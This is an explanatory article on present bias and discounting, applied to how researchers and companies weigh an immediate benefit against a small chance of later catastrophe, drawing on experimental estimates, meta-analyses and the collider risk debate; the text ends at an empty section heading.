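# Present bias in decisions about rare catastrophic risks from research and deployment

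## Present bias and rare catastrophes: the basic ideas

Present bias is the extra weight people give to what happens now over everything that happens later. Behavioural economists have used the idea mostly to explain why people save too little, skip exercise and put off unpleasant work. It is also relevant when a scientist or company decides whether to take a step that brings benefits soon but carries a small chance of very large harm later. Whoever takes the step gets the credit, publication or revenue, while any harm falls mostly on other people.

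A virologist may make a pathogen more transmissible in order to study it and publish the result, at a small risk that the pathogen escapes. Physicists may run an experiment under conditions nobody has produced before, hoping for a discovery and accepting a remote chance of a destructive effect that theory failed to predict. A company may release an AI model that earns money from the first day but that someone might later use to do very large-scale damage.

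Brocas and Carrillo (1999) give the closest formal treatment in *On Rush and Procrastination*. They analysed irreversible activities with a benefit now and an uncertain cost later, and called it "rush" when someone takes such a step too early, at an expected loss. Their applications included job search, promotions and research cooperation between firms. Most of the theory below was also developed for everyday decisions, so applying it to catastrophic risk is an inference.

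### Discounting and the change of mind

To discount an outcome is to give it less weight because it comes later. A discount function D(t) gives the weight that a person attaches today to a benefit or harm t periods away, with D(0) = 1. The literature relies on three such functions:

- **Exponential:** D(t) = δ^t, with delta (δ) between 0 and 1. Each further period of delay removes the same proportion of the weight.
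- **Hyperbolic:** D(t) = 1/(1 + kt). The weight falls steeply over short delays and gently over long ones, and a larger k makes the whole curve steeper.
- **Quasi-hyperbolic, or beta-delta:** D(0) = 1, and D(t) = βδ^t for every t of 1 or more. Beta (β) cuts the weight of everything later than now by the same factor, once. If beta equals 1, the function is exponential. If beta is below 1, the person is present-biased.

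A small loan shows why the choice of discount function matters. Someone is offered 10 dollars in return for paying 12 dollars a week later. In this example, the person enjoys the 10 on receiving it, feels the loss of the 12 on paying it, and has a beta of 0.7 and a delta of 1. Some weeks beforehand, both amounts lie in the future, so the offer is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.7 × 12 = −1.4, and the person plans to refuse. On the day of the loan, the 10 counts in full, so the offer is worth 10 − 0.7 × 12 = +1.6, and the person accepts despite having learned nothing new. Economists call this a preference reversal. The same reversal occurs, with values ten times larger, for a step worth 100 now that carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a loss of 120,000 one period later, because the expected loss (the probability of the harm multiplied by its size) is 120.

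Exponential discounting produces no such reversal. However far away the loan is, the person refuses it with a weekly delta of 0.9 and accepts it with a weekly delta of 0.8. Hyperbolic discounting does produce a reversal, and it comes earlier than under beta-delta. With k at 0.5 per week, the person starts to favour the loan once it is less than three weeks away, whereas under beta-delta they favour it only when the 10 dollars is available immediately.

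How far ahead someone must decide to escape the bias therefore depends on which curve is closer to the truth. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, lean towards beta-delta because they think nearly all the inconsistency arises in choices between now and later, though they concede that little direct evidence compares the two curves. Ainslie, a psychologist who did much of the early work on hyperbolic discounting, prefers the pure hyperbola. The later article *"Eyes Open" Self Control* argues that beta-delta does not readily predict how people resist a temptation while paying full attention to it.

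Using dollars also oversimplifies the example, because discounting applies to experiences, and people may receive a payment and enjoy what it buys at different times. If both the reward and the harm arrive in the future, beta multiplies both and drops out of the comparison. A scientist whose only reward is a promotion in three years therefore has no present bias in favour of publishing today, but one who will feel pride or relief on the day of submission may have considerable bias. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, add that present bias has a limited effect on many decisions if "now" lasts no more than a few hours.

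### How the theory developed

The formal analysis began with Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. Strotz asked whether a person who is free to revise a plan will stick to it when everything turns out as expected, and proved that this happens in general only if the person discounts the future at a constant rate. For example, the person must give 1957 and 1958 the same relative weight in 1957 as in 1956; otherwise the plan chosen in 1956 no longer looks best in 1957. Strotz thought most people start life discounting the near future more steeply and learn to plan consistently through upbringing and social pressure. He deliberately left risk out of the model, which is a gap for anyone applying it to rare disasters.

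Phelps and Pollak (1968) introduced the beta-delta formula in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth* to describe how one generation values the welfare of later ones, so beta originally measured concern for other people. They called the case in which beta equals 1 "perfect altruism", as *Perfect and Total Altruism* (2008) recounts.

Psychologists, meanwhile, arrived at the hyperbolic discount curve through experiments on how animals respond to delayed rewards. Ainslie's *Specious Reward* (1975) connected the economists' remarks on improvident people with the psychology of impulse control, and Ainslie's later survey gathered the evidence that the same curve describes human choices.

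In *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Laibson (1997) applied Phelps and Pollak's formula for successive generations to a single person and named it quasi-hyperbolic. He used it to explain why people might want assets that they cannot easily sell, such as pensions and houses, because they keep savings out of reach of a later impulse to spend.

The term "present-biased preferences" comes from *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999). The paper distinguishes activities with immediate costs, which present-biased people tend to postpone, from activities with immediate rewards, which they tend to do too soon. Risky research and early deployment usually have immediate rewards, while the safety work that should come first has immediate costs. Present bias can therefore lead people to rush the experiment and delay the precautions.

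### One person, several selves

If a person's ranking of the same two options changes with the date, it is unclear which ranking is the person's preference. Economists therefore treat the person at each date as a separate decision-maker, or self, who controls only what happens at that date and cares about later dates in its own way. Strotz wrote of "an infinity of individuals" and compared the problem to brothers who share an estate, where the oldest living brother divides each year's income knowing that he will die before the next division and another brother will take over. Later economists, including Pollak in 1968 and Peleg and Yaari in 1973, modeled the problem as a game with one player per period, in which each self chooses its best action given what later selves will do. This approach was standard by the time Laibson used it.

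Decisions then depend heavily on how the current self expects later selves to behave. A naive decision-maker believes that future selves will share today's wishes about the future, while a sophisticated one knows that they will be present-biased too. O'Donoghue and Rabin also allow for partial naivety, in which a person expects some future bias but underestimates it.

Some weeks before the loan in the example is offered, the naive person plans to refuse it, expects to do so, and sees no reason to take precautions. The sophisticated person foresees accepting, and would give up as much as 1.4 dollars' worth of enjoyment today to prevent it. That person might use a commitment device, which is an arrangement made in advance that removes a later option or makes it less attractive. A partially naive person whose true beta is 0.7, but who expects it to be 0.9 on the day, predicts that the loan will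 then be worth 10 − 0.9 × 12 = −0.8, and so also expects to refuse and does nothing. In this example, any expected beta above about 0.83 has the same effect as complete naivety, so knowing that one is somewhat impulsive may be no protection.

People show signs of both naivety and sophistication. Some pay to restrict their own later choices, though a fully naive person would see no self-control problem to guard against. Others repeatedly say they will start a diet or finish a referee report tomorrow, which is hard to reconcile with full sophistication. Strotz described two responses for someone who foresees the problem. One is precommitment, and the other, which Strotz called consistent planning, is to choose the best of the plans that later selves will carry out. Foresight does not guarantee restraint, because a person who expects to give in later may decide to give in now.

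### What present bias is not

A decision-maker can rush into a large risk for reasons other than present bias. The table compares present bias with three other causes, each acting alone on a decision about a step that brings an immediate benefit of 10 and an expected harm of 12 a week later. Positive values mean the decision-maker goes ahead. Except where noted, beta and delta are 1, and the decision-maker counts the whole harm at its true probability.

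| Decision-maker | Value one week before | Value on the day |
|---|---|---|
| No distortion | −2 | −2 |
| Present bias (beta 0.7) | −1.4 | +1.6 |
| Steady impatience (delta 0.8 per week) | +0.32 | +0.40 |
| Counts a quarter of the harm | +7 | +7 |
| Believes the harm half as likely as it is | +4 | +4 |

Only the present-biased decision-maker refuses in advance and accepts on the day. The others who go ahead had intended to all along.

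Steady impatience is the easiest of these causes to rule out over short delays. A weekly delta of 0.8 would leave next year's events with about one hundred-thousandth of their weight. O'Donoghue and Rabin show in their 2015 article that even someone who cares only 1 per cent more about today than tomorrow, and discounts exponentially, must give events a year away a weight of 0.99^365, or 0.026. Because nobody cares that little about next year, they conclude that any noticeable discounting over days points to present bias. Over decades, however, steady impatience becomes a serious rival explanation. An ordinary-looking delta of 0.97 per year cuts the weight of a harm fifty years away to 22 per cent, while a beta of 0.7 cuts it only to 70 per cent.

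Ignoring harm to others is different from present bias because it concerns whose losses count in a decision. A laboratory head with no present bias may still approve a dangerous experiment, even a year in advance, because outsiders would suffer most of the damage. The history of the beta-delta formula can cause confusion here, since Phelps and Pollak used beta to represent limited concern for later generations, while Laibson used it to represent a person's conflict with their later self. The algebra is identical, but a device that helps people keep to their own plans won't stop someone who planned to let others bear the loss.

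Misjudging a small probability is an error of belief that better information can in principle correct, whereas a present-biased person may know the odds exactly. The two are harder to distinguish in experiments. Ericson and Laibson cite work by Epper, Fehr-Duda and Bruhin, who found that people more prone to distort probabilities also discounted money more hyperbolically. Future payments are never quite certain, so someone who distorts probabilities can appear present-biased. A perfectly rational person can also appear present-biased when it is really uncertain whether a promised reward will arrive.

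### Whose wishes set the standard

To call the reversal a mistake, one has to say which of the two choices was right. O'Donoghue and Rabin recommend judging by "long-run utility", which means setting beta to 1. The loan is then worth 10 − 12 = −2, and the person should refuse it. One argument for this standard is that long-run preferences persist, while each date gets extra weight only when it becomes the present. Strotz had given a related reason, which was that people can probably judge as well as anyone how to divide their resources among future dates, as long as none of those dates is close. The choices to worry about are those that bring satisfaction now and losses later.

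The objection is that the self who accepts the loan is as much the person as the self who planned to refuse it. Ericson and Laibson write of "present focus" rather than "present bias" because "bias" presupposes that the behaviour is an error. A more cautious standard, the Pareto criterion, treats one outcome as better only if no self is worse off under it and at least one is better off. O'Donoghue and Rabin report that this often agrees with long-run utility. But it cannot rank accepting the loan against refusing it, because accepting is worth +1.6 to the self of that day and −1.4 to the selves before it. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim also defends a standard, developed with Rangel, that never overrules a person's choices and, as a result, sometimes cannot rank two outcomes.

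Rasmusen (2012) instead weighs one self's gain against another's loss, much as economists ask whether the winners from a policy could compensate the losers. Rasmusen finds that this test can justify banning a vice, but only when the person cannot borrow freely. None of these proposals has won general agreement, and Strotz considered the ethical questions "basically unanswered if not unanswerable".

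The objection is much weaker for rare catastrophes. It rests on a person's authority over their own life, and a researcher who wants credit today has no comparable authority over the lives of strangers. The long-run view is also incomplete here, because it can leave out harm to other people. A decision-maker with a beta of 1 who counts only a quarter of the harm still goes ahead with the step in the table, even though its expected harm to the world exceeds its expected benefit. Judging such a step from society's side therefore requires both setting beta to 1 and counting the whole loss, whoever bears it.

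## How strong present bias is, and what is known about researchers and managers

The examples so far have assumed a beta of 0.7. The figure matters because the person offered the loan, or the step worth 100 with an expected loss of 120, changes their mind on the day only if beta is below about 0.83. Economists have estimated beta in more than a hundred studies. Their averages fall on both sides of 0.83, with present bias weak for money and stronger for work, food and health. Nobody appears to have measured present bias in scientists or developers deciding whether to take a catastrophic risk.

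### How experiments measure beta

In the older method, participants match amounts of money. A participant names the sum today that is as good as 50 dollars in one month, and then the sum in one month that is as good as 50 dollars in two months. Someone who discounts exponentially gives the same answer twice. If the answers are 40 and 45 dollars, and the person values money in proportion to its amount, then delta is 45/50, or 0.9 per month, and beta is 40/45, or about 0.89.

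Several things can distort these answers. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) point out in *Working Over Time* that a participant who doubts the experimenter will pay in a month has a good reason to prefer cash now. A participant who can borrow or save elsewhere should compare the offer with market interest rates, however they feel about waiting. And few people value money strictly in proportion to its amount.

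Andreoni and Sprenger introduced the convex time budget in 2012 to estimate beta, delta and the declining value of extra money from a single set of choices. Each participant divides a budget between an earlier and a later date, in any proportion, and earns interest on the later portion. The experimenter varies the interest rate, the delay and the starting date, then estimates how fast extra money loses value to people from how sharply they shift money between the dates as the interest rate rises. The experimenter estimates delta from the interest people need in order to wait, and beta from any extra preference for the earlier date when that date is today. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019) report in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* that Andreoni and Sprenger also handed out a researcher's business card to build trust, and split the participation fee between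 the two dates so that both payments were equally troublesome to collect.

An experimenter can test for present bias in one sitting by comparing choices between today and a later date with choices between two future dates. Asking the same people again when the earlier date arrives matches the definition of a preference reversal more closely. Augenblick and colleagues did this, using work instead of money.

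The experimenters recruited 102 people from a participant pool at the University of California, Berkeley, for seven weeks, and promised 100 dollars at the end to everyone who finished. Participants transcribed rows of blurry Greek letters and cleared lines in a version of Tetris, at a little under a minute per task. In week 1 they used sliders to divide tasks between weeks 2 and 3 at five exchange rates, so the total amount of work depended on when they did it. In week 2 they made the same choices again without seeing their earlier answers. The experimenters then picked one choice at random, nine times out of ten from the later set, and the participant had to do the work it specified. Everyone also did ten compulsory tasks of each kind every week before choosing, so they knew how tedious the work was and had to log in regardless of their choices. Doubts about payment can't explain a change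 of mind, because the bonus and its date were the same whatever people chose.

To get from these choices to beta, suppose that the unpleasantness of a week's work grows as (e + 10)^γ. Here e is the number of tasks chosen, 10 is the compulsory minimum, and γ is above 1 because each further task is worse than the last. If doing one task in the first week removes R tasks from the second, the least unpleasant split satisfies:

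- **Chosen in advance:** ((e₁ + 10)/(e₂ + 10))^(γ−1) = δ⁷R
- **Chosen on the day:** ((e₁ + 10)/(e₂ + 10))^(γ−1) = βδ⁷R

Delta is a daily discount factor, so it is raised to the seventh power for a week. Dividing the second equation by the first leaves beta. If γ is 2 and R and delta are both 1, someone with a beta of 0.89 who had planned 25 tasks for each week will do about 23 in the first week and leave 27 for the second.

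The actual shift was about that size. Participants assigned roughly 9 per cent more tasks to the earlier week when they chose a week ahead than when they chose on the day. Reddinger (2025), in *Temptation*, puts the corresponding beta at 0.89 in both the main experiment and a replication. When the same participants divided 20-dollar budgets, with immediate payments in cash, their beta was 0.974. It rose to 0.988, not statistically distinguishable from 1, when the analysis included only three-week delays. Augenblick and colleagues suspect that their participants were rather patient, since everyone who signed up was willing to wait seven weeks for 100 dollars.

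### Averages across studies

Three meta-analyses pool the results of many studies of present bias. Imai, Rutter and Camerer included only experiments with convex time budgets. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, included studies using any method. The largest and newest is *Present Bias in Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (2026), a bachelor's thesis from Charles University in Prague.

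| Meta-analysis | Data | Beta for money | Beta for other rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imai and colleagues | 220 estimates from 28 articles | 0.98; after correction 0.99 to 1.00 | Work: 0.88; after correction 0.90 to 0.99 |
| Cheung and colleagues, 2025 | 86 studies | 0.938 after correction (95% interval 0.905 to 0.972) | 0.750 (95% interval 0.643 to 0.857) |
| *Present Bias in Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* | 1,050 estimates from 130 studies | All rewards together: 0.919; after correction 0.95 to 0.99 | Included in the previous column |

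The corrections adjust for selective reporting. If researchers published all their results, imprecise estimates of beta would scatter evenly around the true value. Instead, they tend to be low, presumably because studies that fail to find present bias are less likely to be published. One correction fits a line relating each estimate to its standard error and takes the line's value where the standard error is zero.

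For work, the method of correction makes a large difference. Imai and colleagues tried three methods, which gave betas of 0.90, 0.93 and 0.99. They settled on a range of 0.90 to 0.93, but the third result would leave almost no present bias, and the calculation is based on only 24 estimates from nine studies. The Prague thesis also reports that the signs of selective reporting are concentrated in field studies and studies of work, but Cheung and colleagues found no evidence of selective reporting for nonmonetary rewards. Reddinger reports that their average for work alone is 0.82, so present bias is weaker for work than for rewards such as food. Plausible averages for work therefore run from 0.82 to 0.99, and in the example of 10 now against 12 later, only the very bottom of that range produces a change of mind.

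Averages also hide how much the studies disagree. *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2021), an earlier version of the same project, included 68 estimates for money. Of these, 57 per cent were significantly below 1, 36 per cent were indistinguishable from 1, and 7 per cent were above 1, which indicates extra weight on the future. The median was 0.96, but a minority of very low estimates pulled the mean down to 0.86. For nonmonetary rewards, the median was 0.86 and the mean 0.72, based on 13 estimates, two of them for food. The 2025 version has more data, but its nonmonetary figure of 0.750 is still based on far fewer estimates than its figure for money.

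Measured present bias for money is probably low more because money is a poor way to measure patience than because people are patient about it, since they may enjoy a payment long after they receive it. Cheung and colleagues note, though, that money still shows some present bias, which should not happen if participants treated every offer as an investment to compare with the bank's rate. The nonmonetary estimates are less certain, but they are the better guide for scientists, because the pride or relief of submitting a paper is more like food or leisure than a bank transfer.

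### Immediate and certain rewards

Present bias fades quickly once the earlier outcome is no longer immediate. Augenblick found in 2018 that a delay of a few hours reduces it substantially, and Reddinger interprets the same results as showing that most of it disappears within two days. If this carries over to research, a laboratory head who must decide on Monday whether to run an experiment on Friday would avoid most of the bias, provided that the reward comes from running the experiment and not from announcing the decision.

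Certainty may matter as much as timing. In most experiments, participants make many choices and only one of them, picked at random, takes effect. Reddinger suspected that this weakens the temptation to postpone work, and tested the idea on 180 online workers in the United States and Canada. They chose how to divide 360 small counting tasks between two consecutive Wednesdays, once on the Monday before and again on the first Wednesday. When each choice had a 1 in 10 chance of taking effect, beta was 0.895, close to the usual result. When workers knew on the first Wednesday that their choice would take effect, beta fell to 0.281. Many more of them postponed nearly all the work than had planned to on the Monday. Waiting reduced the work, from 360 tasks to 288 if all were left until the second Wednesday, but this was true on both decision days and so cannot explain why workers changed their minds.

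The second estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.190, so values from about 0 to 0.65 are compatible with the data. It also depends on a single exchange rate. The difference from the usual design is still statistically clear, and it fits an older result that Reddinger recounts. In 1995, Keren and Roelofsma asked people to choose between hypothetical payments of 50 dollars now and 55 dollars in four weeks, and 82 per cent chose the 50. Only 37 per cent did so when both payments were delayed by about six more months. When each payment had only a 50 per cent chance of arriving, 39 per cent chose the 50 dollars without the added delay and 33 per cent chose it with the delay, so the present bias had almost vanished.

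Publishing a paper or releasing a product brings an immediate and nearly certain reward, while a catastrophe would come later and is very unlikely. If certainty strengthens present bias in such cases too, the standard estimates understate how strong the bias is in these decisions. But Reddinger varied the chance that the whole choice would take effect, including both this week's work and next week's. No participant weighed a certain reward against a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, so applying the result to catastrophic risk is a guess.

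### Evidence on scientists, managers and developers

About three quarters of the estimates in the 2021 version of the Cheung meta-analysis came from university students or the general adult population, split about evenly between the two. A few came from clinical groups and entrepreneurs. Evidence about the people who run laboratories and technology companies is mostly indirect.

*Procrastination and Impatience* (Reuben, Sapienza and Zingales, 2015), the closest study of future managers, followed 284 business students at the University of Chicago. After playing games for money, each student chose between a cheque for their winnings that day and a larger one two weeks later. About 65 per cent took the money at once rather than wait for 2 per cent more, and 13 per cent refused to wait even for 12 per cent more. If that 13 per cent discounted at the same rate all year, they would value money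 a year away at about a twentieth of money today, which is hard to believe of people paying for a business degree.

Steady impatience is even harder to reconcile with how slowly students cashed their cheques. Among those who gave up a return of more than 2 per cent to be paid immediately, 58 per cent then took over two weeks to cash the cheque, and 31 per cent took over four. The impatient students were also slower to apply to the business school and to enter an online game, although delay hurt them in both cases. O'Donoghue and Rabin's theory predicts that the same people will hurry towards rewards and put off chores.

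The results fit present bias well, but Reuben and colleagues did not measure beta. Every choice they offered included payment today, so the data cannot separate a general dislike of waiting from a special attraction to the present. Distrust could also explain some of the behaviour, because a student who feared that the later cheque would never arrive would want the first one in hand, regardless of when they planned to cash it.

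Academic referees provide some evidence about working scientists. Chetty, Saez and Sandor (2014), in *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?*, randomly gave 1,500 referees at an economics journal different deadlines and incentives. Referees with four weeks finished substantially sooner than those with six, and offering 100 dollars for meeting the deadline made them faster still. The quality of their reports did not suffer. The result fits both people who put off unpleasant work and busy people who do the most urgent task first. The experimenters did not ask referees to plan a date in advance and then let them choose again, so their results can't be used to estimate beta. Refereeing is also a chore that requires immediate effort, so it is a better model of delayed safety work than of a rushed experiment.

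The best-known evidence on executives is *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005), a survey of about 400 finance chiefs. Around 80 per cent said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. This short-term behaviour looks more like a response to the stock market than like present bias, because the executives were describing what they would do with no particular quarter at stake. We would expect a present-biased manager to promise restraint in the survey and then make the cuts at the end of the quarter.

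Other work deals more directly with catastrophic risk but is further from measuring present bias. Hyams and co-authors interviewed AI and biotechnology researchers, and Roy-Stang and Davies reviewed biases relevant to AI safety in 2025. Researchers can say in interviews that they feel hurried, and reviewers can explain why present bias might be to blame, but estimating beta requires the same person to face the same choice twice, once when the outcomes are near and once when they are further away.

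### Applying the estimates to expert teams

Scientists and senior managers may be less present-biased than the public. Long training selects for people who can wait, and Cheung and colleagues found less present bias in students than in the general adult population. But they also found more of it in schools and workplaces than in laboratories. Their explanation is that people who sign up for an experiment and arrive on time already have fewer problems with self-control. Student data may therefore reflect a researcher's character fairly well without reliably predicting how that researcher behaves under pressure at work.

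Knowing how someone handles money might not help much in predicting their other decisions either. Augenblick and his co-authors found almost no correlation between a person's present bias for money and for work (−0.05), while Cheung and colleagues found a strong one between money and food in Chinese teenagers (0.60). These two results alone don't settle whether present bias is a stable trait, so a funder could not safely infer from a researcher's sensible pension plan that they would resist publishing a dangerous result.

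A larger gap is that the money and work experiments do not show whether people apply the same discount to harm that will fall on strangers. In those experiments, the person who puts something off or takes the early payment also bears the consequences later.

Teams, boards and committees take many of these decisions. Careful discussion could restrain an impulsive member, and the time needed to call a meeting may push the decision out of the immediate present. But a group can also reverse its decision as the date of a step approaches, even if no member is present-biased. Suppose a two-person board averages its members' valuations of a step with an immediate benefit of 10 and an expected harm of 12 a decade later. One member discounts by 5 per cent a year, which gives the harm a weight of about 0.6, and the other does not discount. If the board decides on the day of the step, the first member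 values it at 10 − 7.2 = +2.8 and the second at −2, so the average is +0.4 and the board goes ahead. If it decides a decade earlier, the first member's valuation is only 0.6 × 2.8 = +1.68 and the second's is still −2, so the average is −0.16 and the board refuses.

Jackson and Yariv (2015), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove the general result that when members discount at different rates, any efficient way of combining their preferences is inconsistent over time unless one member dictates the outcome. In this example, though, the board refuses only if it votes more than about six and a half years ahead, so differences in ordinary discount rates could not explain why a committee sets a safety rule in March and waives it in April.

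A calculation about a particular decision is easier to defend if it uses a range of betas, from about 0.75 to 1, than if it uses any single value. The 0.7 in the standing example is within Cheung and colleagues' interval for nonmonetary rewards, but it assumes more present bias than their average. With a beta of 0.75, the step worth 100 with an expected loss of 120 still looks worth taking on the day, because 100 − 0.75 × 120 = +10. With 0.938, their figure for money, the result is about −13, so the decision-maker keeps to the plan and refuses.

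## How much risk a present-biased decision-maker accepts

A decision-maker who gains something at once, and may cause a loss later, goes ahead if the gain exceeds the weight they give to the expected loss. The rule also fixes the highest risk they will accept:

- **Act if:** B > β × δ^T × s × p × L
- **Break-even probability:** p* = B / (β × δ^T × s × L)

A step brings an immediate benefit B and has probability p of causing a loss of size L, which arrives T periods later. The decision-maker counts a share s of the loss, the part that they would bear, pay for or care about, and discounts it by β for present bias and by δ for each period of delay. The benefit equals the discounted expected loss when B = sβδ^T pL, so the break-even probability is p = B / (sβδ^T L). Halving s, β or δ^T doubles the risk that the decision-maker will accept.

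In the earlier example, a step has a benefit of 100 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a loss of 120,000, so the expected loss is 120. Planning a period ahead, a decision-maker with a beta of 0.7 values the step at 0.7 × (100 − 120) = −14 and refuses it. On the day, the same decision-maker values it at 100 − 0.7 × 120 = +16 and accepts it. With delta and s at 1, this change of mind happens only if the benefit lies between beta times the expected loss and the full expected loss, here between 84 and 120. The decision-maker refuses a step with a smaller benefit on both dates and accepts one with a larger benefit on both. People with a beta above 1 change their minds in the opposite direction. With a beta of 1.1 and the same expected loss, they would plan to take a step with a benefit of 125 and then refuse it on the day.

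A person planning ahead accepts any risk below 1 in 1,200, and the same person on the day accepts any risk below 1 in 840. These probabilities are close together, and risk estimates are seldom precise enough to show whether a step's risk is above or below such a threshold. For example, one group of physicists calculated upper limits ranging from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 billion on the chance that a particle collider would destroy the Earth, depending on their assumptions.

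The rule also requires the harm to come later than the benefit. If a collider experiment could destroy the planet instantly, the harm would come no later than the thrill of running it, and beta would drop out. Later benefits, such as medicines the research might make possible, should be subtracted from the expected loss before beta is applied, because they are delayed too.

### Present bias compared with uncounted harm

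Suppose a company can earn 10 million dollars immediately from a step that might cause a loss of 10 trillion dollars. The table gives the highest risk the company would accept when delta is 1.

| Decision-maker | Weight given to the loss | Highest risk accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Counts the whole loss, no present bias | 1 | 1 in a million |
| Beta of 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.43 in a million |
| Beta of 0.281 | 0.281 | 3.56 in a million |
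| Counts a thousandth of the loss | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Counts a millionth of the loss | 0.000001 | Certainty |

A millionth of the loss is 10 million dollars, exactly what the company earns, so a company that counts no more than a millionth of the loss would take the step unless disaster was certain. Present bias raises the accepted risk far less. Even a beta of 0.281, the very low value Reddinger found when workers knew their choice would take effect, multiplies the accepted risk by less than four.

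The share s could plausibly be as small as a thousandth. A company with assets of 10 billion dollars cannot pay for more than a thousandth of this loss, even if a court orders it to. If its managers care only about what the company pays, s is at most a thousandth. People usually care somewhat about strangers, which raises s, but they would have to care a great deal to bring it near 1.

The dispute over the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider shows how much a judgment of acceptable risk depends on whose losses count. Before the collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, some people feared that it might create "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. Dar and colleagues argued from astronomical evidence that the chance of this over ten years was below 2 in 100 million, and called that limit safe. Kent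 (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied this limit by the world's 6 billion people and got 120 expected deaths. Kent thought no government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The leader of the panel that assessed collider risks for CERN, the European physics laboratory, called this multiplication "absurd".

Kent also compared the collider with British rules on nuclear waste, which capped the yearly risk of killing about five people at 1 in a million. Scaling that to the whole population gave a limit of about 10^−15 per year. Kent then counted future people. If 10 billion people are alive at a time and each lives a century, a billion more years would hold 10^17 lives. Including them tightened the limit by another factor of 10 million, to 10^−22. A beta of 0.7 would have loosened either limit by a factor of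 only 1.43.

Kent's figure for future lives is crude, and he conceded that many people would reject it. He also accepted that a full analysis must include the benefits of the research. His use of expected deaths is harder to fault. He argued that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as certainly killing the expected number of people, and anyone who thinks it is worse should accept even less risk than the rule allows.

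The effects of the two causes also multiply. A company with a beta of 0.7 that counts a thousandth of the loss accepts a risk of 1.43 in 1,000, of which present bias adds 0.43 in 1,000. If the company counted the whole loss, present bias would add only 0.43 in a million. In a single choice, getting the decision-maker to count the whole loss therefore reduces the accepted risk much more than removing their present bias does, and it also reduces the extra risk that any remaining bias adds.

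### Harms that are decades away

When a harm is decades away, delta can no longer be set to 1, and the shape of the discount curve matters too. For someone with a delta of 0.97 per year, a harm 30 years away has a weight of 0.97^30, or 0.40. For a hyperbolic discounter with k at 0.25 per year, the weight is 1/(1 + 0.25 × 30), or 0.12. In the company example, the highest accepted risk rises from 1 in a million to 2.5 in a million with the first weight and 8.5 in a million with the second.

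A k of 0.25 is not extreme for experiments with money. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2001), in *Risky Behavior among Youths*, discuss a study by Green, Fry and Myerson in which twelve students chose between money now and 1,000 dollars later. They estimated from a graph that the typical student valued 1,000 dollars at 625 if it was a year away, 350 if it was five years away and 100 if it was 25 years away. These values imply a k of 0.60, 0.37 and 0.36 respectively. However, the students discounted 10,000 dollars less steeply, so it would be rash to apply these figures to a loss of trillions, even if the sample had been larger.

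Deciding in advance lowers the accepted risk more gradually under hyperbolic discounting than under quasi-hyperbolic discounting. A quasi-hyperbolic discounter with a beta of 0.7 and a delta of 0.97 accepts a risk of 3.6 in a million when deciding on the day and 2.5 in a million when deciding at any earlier date. The hyperbolic discounter accepts 8.5 in a million on the day, 7.0 in a million a year ahead, and 3.1 in a million ten years ahead. If people discount distant harms hyperbolically, a short waiting period before a decision will do little to reduce the risk they accept.

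Some discounting is reasonable, because the future is uncertain. O'Donoghue and Rabin calculate that someone with an even chance of being alive and well in 20 years could justify a delta of about 0.966 per year. This justifies discounting one's own future losses, but not harm to strangers, who will suffer it whether or not the person who caused it is still alive. A researcher who discounts a pandemic in 2060 because they expect to be dead by then is leaving out other people's losses, even if the same discount rate would be reasonable for their own.

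### How people judge rare events

The analysis so far assumes that the decision-maker weights a catastrophe by its probability. People often give rare events too much or too little weight, and which error they make depends partly on how they learned the odds.

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, asked 100 students in Israel to choose between pairs of gambles. Half read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could click each as often as they liked, seeing one random outcome per click, before choosing which gamble to play for money. One problem offered a certain loss of 3 points or a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. The gamble was taken by 36 per cent of the students who read the odds and 72 per cent of those who learned by clicking.

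Many students in the second group had seen too few bad outcomes. The typical student clicked only about 15 times for each problem, and with so few draws a rare event usually turns up less often than its probability implies. All 12 students who had seen the large loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Recent draws also had more influence on choices. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75 per cent of choices, while the first half predicted 59 per cent. This reduces the influence of rare events further, because they have seldom happened recently.

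Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, analysed more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The share of people choosing an option differed by an average of 9.7 percentage points between those who read the odds and those who learned them by sampling. This difference was about 20 points when one option was safe and almost zero when both were risky. With a safe option, the difference also grew as the rare event became rarer. Small samples were the largest cause, but some difference remained even when people's experience closely matched the true odds.

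In these experiments, "rare" events had probabilities of up to 20 per cent and the stakes were small, so applying the results to catastrophes is an inference. The inference is plausible because people learn even less from experience about rarer events. If each run of an experiment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident, a laboratory head who has overseen 100 runs has a 90 per cent chance of never having seen one. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that doctors and parents may disagree about vaccination for a similar reason. A parent reads that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure afterwards, while a doctor remembers many children who were fine.

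Researchers and the public may disagree about dangerous experiments in the same way. Giving researchers the odds in writing should help somewhat. *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive summaries* (2016) cites evidence that written odds lead people to give rare events more weight, mostly when they have little experience but also when they have some.

Someone who underestimates a risk enough accepts the step on both dates, which hides any present bias. Overestimating the risk can offset the bias. For example, a researcher with a beta of 0.7 who treats the 1 in 1,000 risk as 1 in 500 sees an expected loss of 240 and refuses the step worth 100 on both dates. Even overstating the risk by a fifth would prevent the change of mind.

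### Many small risks

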